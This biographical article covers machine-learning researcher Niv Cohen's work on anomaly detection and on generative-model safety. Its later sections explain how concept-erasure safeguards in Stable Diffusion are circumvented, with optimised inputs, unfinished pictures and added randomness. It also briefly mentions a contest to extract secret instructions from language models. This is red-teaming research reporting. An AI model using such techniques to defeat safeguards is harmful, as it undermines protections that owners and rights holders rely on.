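# Niv Cohen: from anomaly detection at the Hebrew University to generative-model safety at NYU

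## Education, posts and collaborators

Niv Cohen is an Israeli machine-learning researcher who works on anomaly detection and on the safety of generative models, the programs that produce images or text. He took his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and then worked at New York University (NYU). Most of his early papers deal with anomaly detection, which means finding samples that differ from a set of normal examples without having seen anomalies in training. His later papers examine safeguards on generative models, namely watermarks, which are hidden signals that let a model's owner recognise the model's output, and methods meant to make an image model forget a concept. On his undated homepage, *About me*, Cohen describes his subject as "detecting unexpected phenomena, with applications to scientific research and AI safety".

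Unexpected faults are hard to detect because an engineer can't collect pictures of them in advance to train an ordinary classifier. The engineer has only examples of normal parts and must decide how far from them is too far. Safeguards on generative models raise a similar problem, because designers test them against the attacks they can think of, and attackers may think of others. Taken together, Cohen's papers address how to detect what nobody foresaw, first in data and later in the models themselves.

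### The Technion and the Hebrew University

Cohen studied physics before moving to computer science. He holds a bachelor's degree in mathematics with physics and a master's degree in physics, both from the Technion in Haifa, Israel, according to the speaker biography in the Technion's *The Success and Challenges of Representation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2023). A later biography, in the Technion's *Addressing the Unexpected* (2026), lists only physics as his undergraduate subject and adds that he studied in the institute's excellence programme. He completed his doctorate at the Hebrew University in 2024 under Yedid Hoshen.

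*Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen, February 2020) was his first anomaly detection paper with Hoshen. It relies on embeddings, as does much of what followed. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a neural network represents an image or a text. Similar items receive similar lists, so the distance between two lists is a rough measure of how alike the items are. Two photographs of the same breed of dog may differ in almost every pixel and still have embeddings that lie close together. Bergman and colleagues took a network that others had already trained on a large collection of labelled photographs, computed the embedding of every normal image, and flagged a new image as anomalous if its embedding lay far from its nearest normal neighbours. The method needs no examples of anomalies, but the embeddings must reflect the difference the user cares about,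 and several of Cohen's later papers deal with cases where they do not.

These papers usually measure success by ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives every sample a score, and ROC-AUC is the chance that a random positive case (here, an anomaly) scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, though many papers report the figure as a percentage. For example, three anomalies and four normal images form twelve pairs. If the anomaly scores higher in eleven of them, the ROC-AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

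ROC-AUC does not depend on the alarm threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors. It also does not depend on how rare anomalies are, so a high score can be misleading. A detector that catches 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 10% of normal samples will typically have a ROC-AUC above 0.9. But if only one sample in a thousand is an anomaly, it will raise about 110 false alarms for every anomaly it catches. Watermarking researchers often fix the false-alarm rate first. *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2026), which Cohen co-wrote, reports how many watermarked images a detector recognises when it wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones.

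Hoshen co-authored nearly all the papers from the Jerusalem years, and a small group of other researchers appears repeatedly. Liron Bergman was joint first author of the 2020 paper. Tal Reiss was joint first author with Cohen of PANDA (2021), a method that adapts a pretrained network to the available normal images, and later led two papers on which embeddings suit anomaly detection. Jonathan Kahana and Cohen worked on nuisance factors, which are variations in an image that are irrelevant to what the user wants to inspect. Issar Tzachor worked with Cohen on anomalies in which every part is normal but the combination is unusual. Ron Abutbul worked with Cohen on recognising images from outside the training distribution when the training images have no class labels.

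Some of Cohen's work in this period was outside anomaly detection. He studied disentanglement, the separation of factors that a representation mixes together, with Aviv Gabbay and Hoshen. Zoe Piran and Mor Nitzan worked with Cohen and Hoshen to apply a related idea to measurements of single cells, in a paper published in *Nature Biotechnology* in January 2024. In 2022 Cohen was first author of a paper with Rinon Gal, Eli Meirom, Gal Chechik and Yuval Atzmon on personalising vision-language models, which link pictures with text, to recognise a particular user's own objects. Most of these names appear in *Niv Cohen*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, but the entry is a poor basis for counting his papers because it includes a journal article on representing tables as images that appears to be by a namesake.

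Cohen won a 2024 Blavatnik Prize for Outstanding Israeli Doctoral Students in Computer Science. Tel Aviv University awards the prize with funding from the Blavatnik Family Foundation. In the second round, a jury of computer scientists from several Israeli universities chose four winners and four honourable mentions (Tel Aviv University, *Blavatnik Prizes for Computer Science Awarded to Doctoral Fellows*, 2022). Doctoral students and recent graduates from any Israeli university were eligible. The similarly named Blavatnik Awards for Young Scientists in Israel are a separate programme for researchers who already hold faculty posts.

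### New York University

At NYU Cohen worked with Chinmay Hegde, a professor at the Tandon School of Engineering. His affiliation changed from the Hebrew University to NYU between the middle of 2023 and the spring of 2024. In May 2023 the Technion and Tel Aviv University both introduced him as a doctoral student in Jerusalem (*The Success and Challenges of Representation-Based Anomaly Detection*, 2023). The August 2023 preprint of his first paper on concept erasure (changing a trained model so that it no longer generates a chosen object, style or person) lists him at the Hebrew University, and the version for ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, lists him at NYU. On his homepage, in text that mentions the conference as upcoming, he describes himself as a postdoc in New York.

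The two periods overlap. Cohen was writing papers with Hegde in 2023, before receiving his degree. A paper he wrote with Hoshen and Daniel Winter on classifying the nodes of a graph came out in February 2024. He received a scholarship for outstanding postdoctoral fellows in data science from VATAT, the budgeting committee of Israel's Council for Higher Education.

Cohen worked on concept erasure mainly with Minh Pham and Kelly Marshall. With Hegde and Govind Mittal, they first showed how to circumvent existing erasure methods. In April 2024 the same group, without Mittal, proposed a more robust one. Cohen and Hegde also worked with Benjamin Feuer on neural networks that make predictions from tables of data. They released a preprint in November 2023 and a longer paper in February 2024, the second with a wider group that included Frank Hutter and Colin White. With Yuval Lemberg, Cohen entered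 a 2024 contest in which teams tried to protect a secret in a language model's instructions, or to extract other teams' secrets. Their team, Hestia, came first in defence and third in attack.

Cohen wrote the watermarking paper *Hidden in the Noise* (Arabi, Feuer and colleagues, 2024) with Kasra Arabi, Feuer, R. Teal Witter and Hegde, all of whom were also at NYU. By April 2026 he had co-written another watermarking paper (Müller and colleagues) with Pham, the independent researcher Anubhav Jain, Jonathan Petit of the chip company Qualcomm, Shingo Kodama of Middlebury College, and Andreas Müller, Denis Lukovnikov and Asja Fischer of Ruhr University Bochum.

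Much of Cohen's work at NYU concerns diffusion models, which generate images from random noise, usually guided by a text prompt. A neural network repeatedly estimates the noise remaining in the picture, and the program removes some of it each time until a clean image is left.

The initial noise is the random array from which the model starts an image. In DDIM, the sampling procedure that Arabi and colleagues use, this noise is the only source of randomness, so the same model, prompt and initial noise always produce the same image. Changing the noise but keeping the prompt produces a different picture of the same thing.

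Inversion means running a diffusion model backwards to estimate the initial noise behind an image. Arabi and colleagues write a generation step in simplified form as

x<sub>t</sub> = x<sub>t+1</sub> + ε(x<sub>t+1</sub>),

where t counts down from pure noise to the finished image at t = 0, and ε is the correction that the network computes. An exact reversal would require the correction for the noisier image x<sub>t+1</sub>, but that image is precisely what one is trying to recover. Inversion therefore uses the correction for the image one already has:

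x<sub>t+1</sub> = x<sub>t</sub> − ε(x<sub>t</sub>).

Neighbouring steps differ little, so the substitution introduces little error at each step. Errors can still build up over a whole run, and whoever inverts an image often does not know the prompt that produced it, so the recovered noise is only an approximation. That is enough for many purposes. Two independent random arrays of this size have almost nothing in common, and Arabi and colleagues found that the recovered noise is far more similar to the true initial noise than to any other. An owner who has kept a record of the noises in use, or can regenerate them, can then work out which one an image came from.

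This method is technically similar to the one in Cohen's first paper with Hoshen, although the two papers have different aims. Both methods turn an image into a list of numbers, compare that list with a collection of known ones and apply a threshold. An anomaly detector flags an image when its list is far from everything in the collection, while a watermark detector flags it when the list is close to one particular entry.

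### "Addressing the Unexpected"

Cohen explained how he sees his work fitting together in a talk titled "Addressing the Unexpected – Anomaly Detection and AI Safety". Bar-Ilan University announced it for 27 November 2025 (*Addressing the Unexpected*, 2025). Three Technion faculties then scheduled the same talk: data and decision sciences on 25 January 2026, computer science on 28 January, and electrical and computer engineering on 4 February. The data and decision sciences faculty described it as a job talk.

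Cohen writes at the start of the abstract that AI models are taking up a growing part of people's lives, while our understanding of how they behave in unexpected situations is "drifting even further out of reach". He sees significant risks in this gap for users, model owners and society at large. He does not measure the gap in the abstract, and his claim is broader than any single experiment could establish. Owners face a specific risk if, for example, an attacker can put a company's watermark on an illegal image, because the company may take the blame for a picture that its model never made.

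Cohen then divides his research into detecting anomalous samples, unexpected model behaviour and unexpected security threats. The anomaly detection papers clearly belong in the first category. For security threats he names attacks on image watermarks, the subject of the second half of the talk. Unexpected model behaviour is harder to match with particular papers. Concept erasure is the most likely candidate, since a model that still produces a supposedly erased concept is behaving in a way its owner did not expect. But researchers often bring out that behaviour with deliberately chosen inputs, so one could equally call it a security threat.

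The division is also retrospective. The abstract for Cohen's May 2023 talk at the Technion dealt entirely with anomalies in images and did not mention AI safety. He named nuisance variation and odd combinations of normal parts as the open problems. His papers on tables and on single cells do not fit easily under any of the later talk's three headings. The newer work also differs in kind from the older, because an attacker can study a watermark detector and adapt to it, whereas a scratch on a machine part stays the same whatever detector the factory installs. Methods that detect scratches well may therefore offer little protection against attackers.

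### Position in 2026

Cohen has left his post with Hegde. The VIDA Center's *Niv Cohen*, a profile page at the NYU research centre where he worked, lists him among its alumni and states that he "was a Research Scientist" there. The page has no date, but it read this way by June 2026. The Technion's biographies from January and February of that year give his title as postdoctoral researcher at NYU, and the April 2026 paper with Müller also carries an NYU affiliation, so the departure probably falls in the first half of 2026. (An affiliation on a paper can reflect where an author did the work, and is weak evidence of where the author was on the day it appeared.)

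No public announcement of a later post had been found by early December 2026. The job talk indicates that Cohen was a candidate for a position at the Technion in January, but it isn't evidence that the Technion appointed him.

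## Anomaly detection at the Hebrew University, 2020–2024

A classifier trained on labelled faults works only when the faults are of a few known kinds. Bergman and colleagues give the example of a disease that has not yet emerged, which such a classifier cannot recognise. Similarly, in a factory, a classifier trained on photographs of dents may miss a product that carries the wrong label. Cohen and his co-authors therefore usually trained on normal examples alone and used anomalies only for testing.

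Testing a detector requires many anomalies, and researchers often get them by repurposing a dataset built for classification. CIFAR-10, for example, contains small colour photographs in ten categories. The tester treats one category, such as cats, as normal, gives the detector 5,000 cat pictures, and counts every test image from the other nine categories as an anomaly. The tester repeats this for each category and averages the ROC-AUC (given here as a percentage). A ship among cats is a much more obvious anomaly than a scratch on a screw, so a high score on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence of a good detector than it may seem.

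### Scoring by nearest neighbours

Before 2020 the leading detectors trained a network on an artificial task, such as recognising by how much someone had rotated a normal image. Their designers expected the network to do well on new normal images and badly on anomalies. Bergman and colleagues dropped the artificial task and relied on embeddings from a pretrained network, in this case one trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. For a new image y with embedding f<sub>y</sub>, their anomaly score is

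d(y) = (1/k) Σ ‖f − f<sub>y</sub>‖²,

where the sum runs over the k normal embeddings f that lie closest to f<sub>y</sub>. The score is therefore the mean squared distance to the k nearest normal examples.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, three normal images have the embeddings (1, 2), (2, 2) and (2, 4), and k = 2. A new image at (2, 3) is at a squared distance of 1 from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its score is 1. An image at (5, 6) is at squared distances of 13 and 25 from its two nearest neighbours, so its score is 19. With a threshold of 5, the detector passes the first image and flags the second. Real embeddings of this kind have about two thousand numbers, but the calculation is the same.

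This simple method scored 92.5% on CIFAR-10, against 90.1% for the best rotation-based detector. The difference was larger where training images were scarce. On a dataset of flowers with ten training pictures per category, the scores were 93.9% and 65.9%. The number of neighbours, k, made little difference, though two usually worked best. Bergman and colleagues also found that when the training set contained unnoticed anomalies, discarding the half of the images farthest from their neighbours recovered much of the lost accuracy.

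The method did far worse on a reversed CIFAR-10 test, which treated nine categories as normal and the tenth as anomalous. Its score fell to 71.7%, still ahead of a rotation-based method at 61.7%. The normal images in this version vary widely, and an anomalous cat may lie close to a normal dog.

### Locating the defect

*Sub-Image Anomaly Detection with Deep Pyramid Correspondences* (Cohen and Hoshen, 2020) applied the nearest-neighbour idea to parts of an image to show an inspector where the fault is, which a score for the whole image does not. The method, SPADE, starts with the whole-image score. For a suspect image, it then retrieves the most similar normal images, 50 of them in the factory tests, and collects the embeddings of every location in those images. It scores each location in the suspect image by the mean squared distance to the closest embeddings in the collection. A scratch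 on a hazelnut scores high because it has no close match among intact hazelnuts, while the rest of the shell scores low.

The embedding of a location has to capture both fine detail and surroundings. Early layers of an image network keep fine detail but cover little context, while later layers cover more context at a coarser resolution. SPADE joins features from three layers, with grids of 56 × 56, 28 × 28 and 14 × 14 locations. This stack is the "pyramid" in the paper's title.

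Cohen and Hoshen tested SPADE on MVTec AD, a collection of factory-style photographs covering ten kinds of object and five textures. It scored 85.5% for whole images and 96.0% for individual pixels, while the best competing methods in their comparison reached 83.9% and 89%. Because large defects contain more pixels, a method can get a high pixel score while missing small defects. Cohen and Hoshen therefore also reported per-region overlap, which gives every defect equal weight. On that measure SPADE scored 91.7% and the best single competitor 85.7%. Using only one layer of the pyramid lowered SPADE's score to between 87.7% and 89.6%.

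### Adapting the network to normal data

Neither method changed the pretrained network. Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *PANDA*, asked whether further training on the normal images would improve the embeddings. They adjusted the network ψ to reduce

L = Σ ‖ψ(x) − c‖²,

where the sum runs over the normal training images x, and c is a fixed point, typically the average of their original embeddings. Training pulls the normal images towards c. Anomalies move too, but at first they move less, so they stand out more clearly.

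The network can reduce L to zero by giving every image, including anomalies, the embedding c, which makes detection impossible. Reiss and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse, and useful features begin to deteriorate well before it is complete. Engineers would normally stop training when performance on a validation set peaks, but here the validation set contains no anomalies, so they cannot tell when detection performance peaks.

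They proposed three remedies. The simplest stops training after a fixed number of steps. The second saves copies of the network at intervals and scores a new image with each copy, dividing the image's distance from c by the average distance of the training images at that stage. The largest ratio becomes the image's score, so in effect the stopping point is chosen separately for each image. The third, elastic regularisation, estimates how much each weight mattered for the original ImageNet task and penalises changes to the important ones. The results below are mean ROC-AUC percentages from Reiss and colleagues.

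| Dataset | No adaptation | Fixed stopping | Per-image stopping | Elastic regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5 | 96.2 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 94.6 | 94.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 94.5 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 |
| Cats and dogs | 96.0 | 91.9 | 95.7 | 97.3 |
| DIOR (aerial images) | 93.0 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 94.3 |

Fixed stopping works well except on datasets where the network collapses early. On the cats and dogs dataset, it did worse than no adaptation. Elastic regularisation never did worse than the unadapted network, though it did no better on CIFAR-100. MVTec AD was too small for this kind of adaptation.

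Reiss and colleagues also tried outlier exposure, which uses outside images as stand-ins for the anomalies. This raised the CIFAR-10 score to 98.9% but lowered the Fashion-MNIST score to 91.8%. The clothing pictures are all greyscale, so normal and anomalous items look more like each other than like the outside photographs.

### Differences that should not count

In the abstract of his May 2023 talk at the Technion, Cohen observed that a sample can be an important anomaly to one person and an uninteresting outlier to another. Distance in an embedding does not settle which of them is right. *Red PANDA* (Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen, 2022) gives the example of a system that looks for traffic violations. If all the taxi drivers in the normal footage are women and all the bus drivers are men, the detector may flag a woman who is driving a bus lawfully, because the combination is unfamiliar. This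 would be both a false alarm and discriminatory.

Their method requires the user to label only the attribute to ignore. This is realistic because a user who can't list every possible violation may still know that the driver's sex is irrelevant. Existing models can sometimes supply the labels; in one trial, an off-the-shelf model distinguished photographs of shoes from sketches with 99.97% accuracy.

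Red PANDA divides the normal images into groups by the labelled attribute, for example photographs and sketches. Training pushes apart the embeddings within each group, which tends to spread every group evenly over the same sphere. When both groups fill the sphere in the same way, an embedding's position reveals little about whether the image is a photograph or a sketch. A second network has to rebuild each image from its embedding and label, so the embedding must retain the information that the label doesn't provide. Nearest-neighbour scoring then proceeds as before. Cohen and colleagues found that a photograph of a boot often lands near a sketch of a boot, although matching the groups overall does not guarantee this.

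To test the method, they withheld some harmless combinations from training, such as a normal object seen from a particular camera angle. On SmallNORB, which pictures objects from many angles, the strongest competitor ranked these combinations as more anomalous than familiar images 87.0% of the time. Red PANDA did so 58.1% of the time, where 50% would be ideal. Its overall anomaly detection score was only slightly higher, at 95.3% against 94.8%, so most of the improvement would not show up in the usual benchmark figure. On the shoe dataset, where photographs and sketches differ widely, overall detection rose to 78.1% from 57.4% for the next best method, but the harmless combinations still ranked above familiar images 71.1% of the time. The method also needs the groups to have broadly similar contents, and the tests used synthetic or curated images, whose attributes are easier to separate than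 those of ordinary photographs.

### Normal parts in the wrong combination

SPADE detects anomalies by finding parts of an image that have no normal match, but some faulty products contain no such part. In one category of MVTec LOCO, a dataset built around this problem, a normal bag holds two screws, two nuts and two washers. A bag with three nuts and one washer is faulty, although each item is normal.

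*Set Features for Anomaly Detection* (Cohen, Tzachor and Hoshen, 2023) describes an image by the distribution of its patches' embeddings. Averaging the embeddings would lose too much information. For example, the sets {1, 3} and {2, 2} have the same average but different histograms, which count how many values fall in each range. A full histogram over all the embedding dimensions would be too large to compute, so the method, SINBAD, projects the embeddings onto many random directions. Each projection turns every patch into a single number, and SINBAD makes a histogram of these numbers for each direction. It then joins the histograms into one description of the image. The anomaly score is the distance between this description and those of normal images, adjusted for correlations between the histogram counts.

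SINBAD averaged 91.2% on these logical anomalies, compared with 86.0% for GCAD, a method designed for the same problem, and 71.0% for SPADE. On the bags of screws, SINBAD scored 81.1%, GCAD 56.0%, and SPADE 46.8%, which is no better than guessing. But SINBAD ignores where the parts are, and on boxes of pushpins, where position matters, it scored 88.9% to GCAD's 97.5%.

SINBAD was also weaker on ordinary dents and scratches, scoring 85.5% against a reported 94.7% for EfficientAD, a detector designed for such local damage. Averaging the two methods' scores gave 92.7% on logical anomalies and 95.8% on local damage, better than either method alone. Cohen and colleagues recommend such combinations when the user does not know what kind of anomaly to expect. The evidence for images is narrow, because only one dataset of logical anomalies existed when they wrote. SINBAD also averaged 96.8% on five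 time-series datasets, where the best earlier method had reached 94.4%.

### How much should an embedding contain?

The group published two papers on this question whose titles seem to conflict. In *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations*, Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2022) credit most of the field's recent progress to better embeddings. A newer pretrained network, further trained on normal images, reached 98.4% on CIFAR-10, leaving little room for improvement on that benchmark. But cluttered scenes remained hard, and none of the three methods the team tried exceeded 62% when photographs of vehicles were treated as normal and bicycles as the anomaly.

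In *No Free Lunch*, Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) warn that embeddings can also contain too much information. They give the example of an explorer ranking the stones in a mine from most to least unusual. One stone is the largest, another the hardest, another the softest. The more properties the explorer considers, the less any single one affects the ranking.

Their mathematical model describes each sample by d independent attributes. In normal samples every attribute follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An anomaly differs only in that the mean of one attribute has shifted by Δ. The detector adds up the squares of all the attributes and flags a large total. For normal samples the total averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). The anomaly adds Δ² on average, however many attributes there are. If Δ = 3, the anomaly adds 9. With 50 attributes the standard deviation is 10,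 so 9 is a noticeable increase. With 5,000 attributes the standard deviation is 100, and the same increase almost disappears in the noise. For a fixed false-alarm rate and large d, the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate is approximately

Δ² e<sup>−y²/2</sup> / √(4πd),

where y is the number of standard deviations by which the threshold exceeds the normal average. Quadrupling the number of attributes halves the detector's advantage over guessing.

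The features of real embeddings are not independent and normally distributed, so the theorem illustrates a mechanism and does not predict how any particular network will perform. The experiments fit the theorem reasonably well. On a medical dataset with eight measurements per patient, detection of diabetes improved as Reiss and colleagues added the four most relevant measurements and worsened as they added the rest. On celebrity photographs, nearest-neighbour scoring detected an unusual beard style with a ROC-AUC of only 60.6%, while a simple classifier trained on the same embeddings with labelled anomalies reached 94.2%. The embeddings therefore contained information about the beard style, but the distances between them mostly reflected other differences between the photographs. Part of the gap, however, must come from the classifier having been trained on anomalies.

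The two papers are compatible if a "better" embedding means one suited to the task, not simply a richer one. The vehicle experiment from the 2022 paper supports this reading. Cropping each photograph to the object raised PANDA's score from 61.5% to 77.0% without improving the underlying network, probably in part because it removed irrelevant background. According to the earlier paper, a network also cannot determine which attributes matter. For example, a company looking for new car models and one looking for dangerous driving would each regard the other's anomalies as false alarms.

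*No Free Lunch* leads to a rule for choosing attributes, which *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) states: a detector should use the smallest set that includes the anomalous one. Nobody can apply the rule exactly, because the anomalous attribute is unknown in advance. A partial guess can improve or worsen detection, depending on whether it is right. On images of cars, training the network to recognise the relevant attribute gave an average of 83.3%, while training it on an irrelevant one gave 64.3%. Not knowing the relevant attribute is a serious obstacle to any universal detector that relies on distance from normal data. Reiss and colleagues did not analyse other kinds of detectors, and a user with even a few labelled anomalies can avoid much of the problem.

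### Personal objects and single cells

Cohen applied related ideas outside anomaly detection. At NVIDIA Research, Cohen, Gal and colleagues (2022), in *This is my unicorn, Fluffy*, taught a vision-language model to recognise a user's own possessions from a few photographs. They left the model unchanged and learned an embedding for a new "word", which the user could include in an ordinary sentence to search for, say, a favourite skirt on a stone path. Their retrieval score, which is higher when the right image appears nearer the top of the results, was 28.4%, against 18.8% for the strongest alternative. Piran, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Disentanglement of single-cell data with biolord*, separated known influences on a cell's gene activity, such as a drug, from everything else. Unlike Red PANDA, which discards the labelled attribute, biolord keeps it so that a biologist can change it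 to predict how an untreated cell would respond to a drug. For nine drugs absent from training, its predictions had an average r² of 0.76 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.51 for a leading specialised method. Its predictions for new combinations of known attributes can be unreliable when those attributes are correlated.

### Image anomaly detection in 2026

Later methods have surpassed the benchmark figures from 2020. *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports 99.0% for whole images on MVTec AD, using one model for all fifteen categories, compared with SPADE's 85.5%. Its pixel-level ROC-AUC is 97.3%, little higher than SPADE's 96.0%, but this measure is a poor guide to what remains unsolved. *MambaADv2* (2026) reaches 97.9% on this measure for images of audio jacks, but its average precision is only 24.1%, which means that many of the pixels it marks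 as defective are normal. *ISP-AD* (2025), a study of real factory images, found pixel-level ROC-AUC above 99% alongside region-overlap scores as low as 4.1%. It also found that how well detectors trained without defect labels worked depended strongly on the imaging method, the preprocessing and the appearance of the defects.

Researchers still detect anomalies by comparing new data with stored normal examples. The best-known method that does this is PatchCore, which Karsten Roth and colleagues published in 2022. Like SPADE, it compares patches of a new image with patches from normal images. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) adapts it to streaming data, and *Bounded AUKS* (2026), which proposes a new way to evaluate detectors, includes PatchCore among the methods it compares.

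## Testing safety measures in generative models, 2023–2025

Around the time he moved to NYU, Cohen began testing generative models, especially models that someone had already tried to make safe. This is a form of red teaming, or testing a system by trying to make its safeguards fail. Most of this work concerns concept erasure in Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download.

### Why and how developers erase concepts

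Image models learn from huge collections of pictures gathered automatically from the web, so they may learn to imitate an artist's style without permission or to reproduce a trademarked object. Concept erasure addresses this by editing a model that has already been trained. The alternative is to delete the relevant pictures and train the model again, but Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* that collections of this size are extremely hard to filter and that retraining an existing model whenever regulations change is often too expensive.

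Some safeguards leave the model's weights alone and steer or screen its output while it runs. People who have the weights can bypass these, so later methods change the weights themselves. Many of them edit the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates new values for these layers directly. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) instead trains the model further, aiming for a new distribution of images

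P\*(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)<sup>η</sup>,

where P(x) is the original probability of image x, P(c | x) is how well the image fits the concept's name c, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the concept is "Van Gogh", η = 1, and two images were equally likely before the edit. If one fits the name with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.1, the first becomes one-eighth as likely as the second.

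The formula includes the name c, which is a possible weakness. Training that always uses the words "Van Gogh" may change how the model responds to those words but leave its ability to generate images in that style largely intact.

At ICLR 2024, Cohen and his co-authors presented *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-To-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall et al., 2024), in which they examined seven erasure methods and found that none had fully removed its target. They concluded that erasure after training is brittle and questioned whether it belongs among the tools of AI safety. Hegde went further in NYU Tandon's announcement of the paper, arguing that preventing bad content requires changes to the training itself.

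Following that advice means facing the cost and filtering problems that make erasure attractive, and it may not be sufficient. In the task-vector paper, Pham and colleagues note that a capable enough model could produce unwanted content it has never seen an example of by combining ideas it does know. By the same reasoning, a model trained without any Van Gogh paintings might produce a fair imitation from a description of thick, swirling brushstrokes.

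### Subtracting a concept

The group's own erasure method uses a task vector, an idea that Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues had introduced for other kinds of model. Pham and colleagues first train a copy of the model to produce the unwanted concept more readily. The task vector τ is the resulting change in the weights:

τ = θ<sub>ft</sub> − θ<sub>pre</sub>,

where θ<sub>pre</sub> stands for the original weights and θ<sub>ft</sub> for the weights after the extra training, or fine-tuning. They then move the original weights the opposite way:

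θ<sub>new</sub> = θ<sub>pre</sub> − ατ,

where α is the strength of the edit. If fine-tuning on pictures of French horns raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.56, then τ for that weight is 0.06. With α = 1.75 the edited weight is 0.50 − 1.75 × 0.06 = 0.395. The same subtraction applies to every weight in the part of the model that the developer chooses to edit.

The edit does not depend on a particular prompt because the fine-tuning pictures all have empty captions. The copy learns to draw French horns whatever the user types, so the subtraction should make horns less likely for any prompt. A method that trains on the words "French horn" may not work for other wordings.

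Pham and colleagues turned this difference into a definition of safety. Most erasure methods, in their account, try to lower the chance of an unwanted image for a short list of known prompts, which gives no guarantee for any prompt outside the list. Averaging over all the prompts that users will type would be better, but nobody knows that distribution in advance, and attackers can change it. Their alternative, unconditional safety, asks how complex a prompt has to be before it can succeed. It is the smallest complexity L for which

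max<sub>p ∈ D<sub>L</sub></sub> P(G(p) ∈ U) > ε,

where D<sub>L</sub> is the set of prompts of complexity L, G(p) is the image that the model generates from prompt p, U is the set of unwanted images and ε is the risk the developer will tolerate. A larger L means a safer model.

Nobody can calculate this for a full-sized image model, so the team used a tiny one that draws handwritten digits. Its prompts are lists of eight numbers, and complexity is the number of different values each number can take. Five values give 5<sup>8</sup> = 390,625 prompts, few enough to check exhaustively, while six give about 1.7 million. The team erased the digit 0 in two ways. After they retrained the model to draw other digits for the 0 prompt, some prompts at complexity five still produced a 0 with very high probability. The other method, the task-vector edit, kept the probability lower at every complexity they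 checked. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but Stable Diffusion represents each word of a prompt by hundreds of numbers, so its prompts can't be checked exhaustively.

For Stable Diffusion they therefore relied on a sample of 100 varied inputs that all make the unedited model draw the target. They recorded the closest resemblance to the target that any of these inputs produced after the edit, and used this figure to choose α and the layers to edit. Prompts from another research group brought back Van Gogh's style in seven other erased models, but not in the model they had edited.

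Resisting determined attempts to produce the concept takes a much larger α than suppressing it when a user asks for it by name, and a large α damages unrelated pictures. Leaving some layers unedited reduces the damage, though the best choice of layers varies with the concept. The paper's examples use a full edit for Van Gogh and a partial one for the French horn. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how to erase many concepts at once without serious deterioration, and that no test can cover attacks nobody has invented yet.

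### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

When a model edited to erase golf balls receives the prompt "a picture of a golf ball" and draws a meadow, this shows only that the words no longer lead to a golf ball. A developer may take it as proof that the concept is gone, but even an unedited model draws something coherent when the prompt is a string of random letters. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) set out to distinguish two explanations. In guidance-based avoidance, the model steers away from the concept but can still draw it. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes less likely to draw the concept under any circumstances.

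By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image given a prompt is proportional to P(x), the chance that the model would draw the image with no prompt, multiplied by P(c | x), the fit between the image and the prompt. Avoidance changes P(c | x) but leaves P(x) as it was, so anything other than the prompt that pushes the model towards pictures of golf balls may bring them back. Destruction lowers P(x), which makes such a push much less likely to work.

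Nobody can read these probabilities directly from a large model, so Lu and colleagues gathered several kinds of indirect evidence. They measured

- whether any text input, found by automated search, still produces the concept;
- whether the model can complete a picture of the concept when part of the picture is missing or the picture is at an early stage of generation;
- whether the ordinary prompt produces the concept when generation is more random than usual;
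- what the model draws in place of the concept as the erasure becomes stronger.

The final version, for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, adds a test of whether a separate classifier can steer the model back to the concept. Lu and colleagues report that this test revealed traces of the concept even in models that had passed other tests.

A search for a suitable input may itself supply information that the model had lost, so success does not prove that the model had kept it. An unfinished picture of a church likewise gives the model some information about the church. The randomness test adds no such information, so it is better evidence that the model still stores the concept. However, Lu and colleagues scored the best of many attempts, so their test is better evidence of whether a concept can reappear than of how often a user would see it. They also sketch a proof that added randomness gives the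 concept a non-zero chance of returning, but the proof assumes, rather than shows, that traces of the concept remain in the model.

The team ran the tests on seven erasure methods, using ten objects (including a church, a parachute, a chainsaw and a golf ball) and the art styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. Besides UCE and the task vector, the methods included ESD-x, which changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u, which changes the wider image network. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the model worse at reproducing pictures of the concept. RECE repeats a UCE-like calculation to catch what earlier rounds missed, and STEREO searches for inputs that defeat the erasure, then trains the model against them. Team members had helped to create four of the seven methods, with Rohit Gandikota and David Bau contributing to UCE and both versions of ESD, and Pham, Hegde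 and Cohen to the task-vector method.

The table gives the main results from the May 2025 preprint. The first four columns of figures show how often, in per cent, a classifier recognised the erased concept, so lower is better. The last shows how often it recognised concepts the developer meant to keep, so higher is better.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised input | Unfinished picture | Added randomness | Unrelated concepts |
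|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

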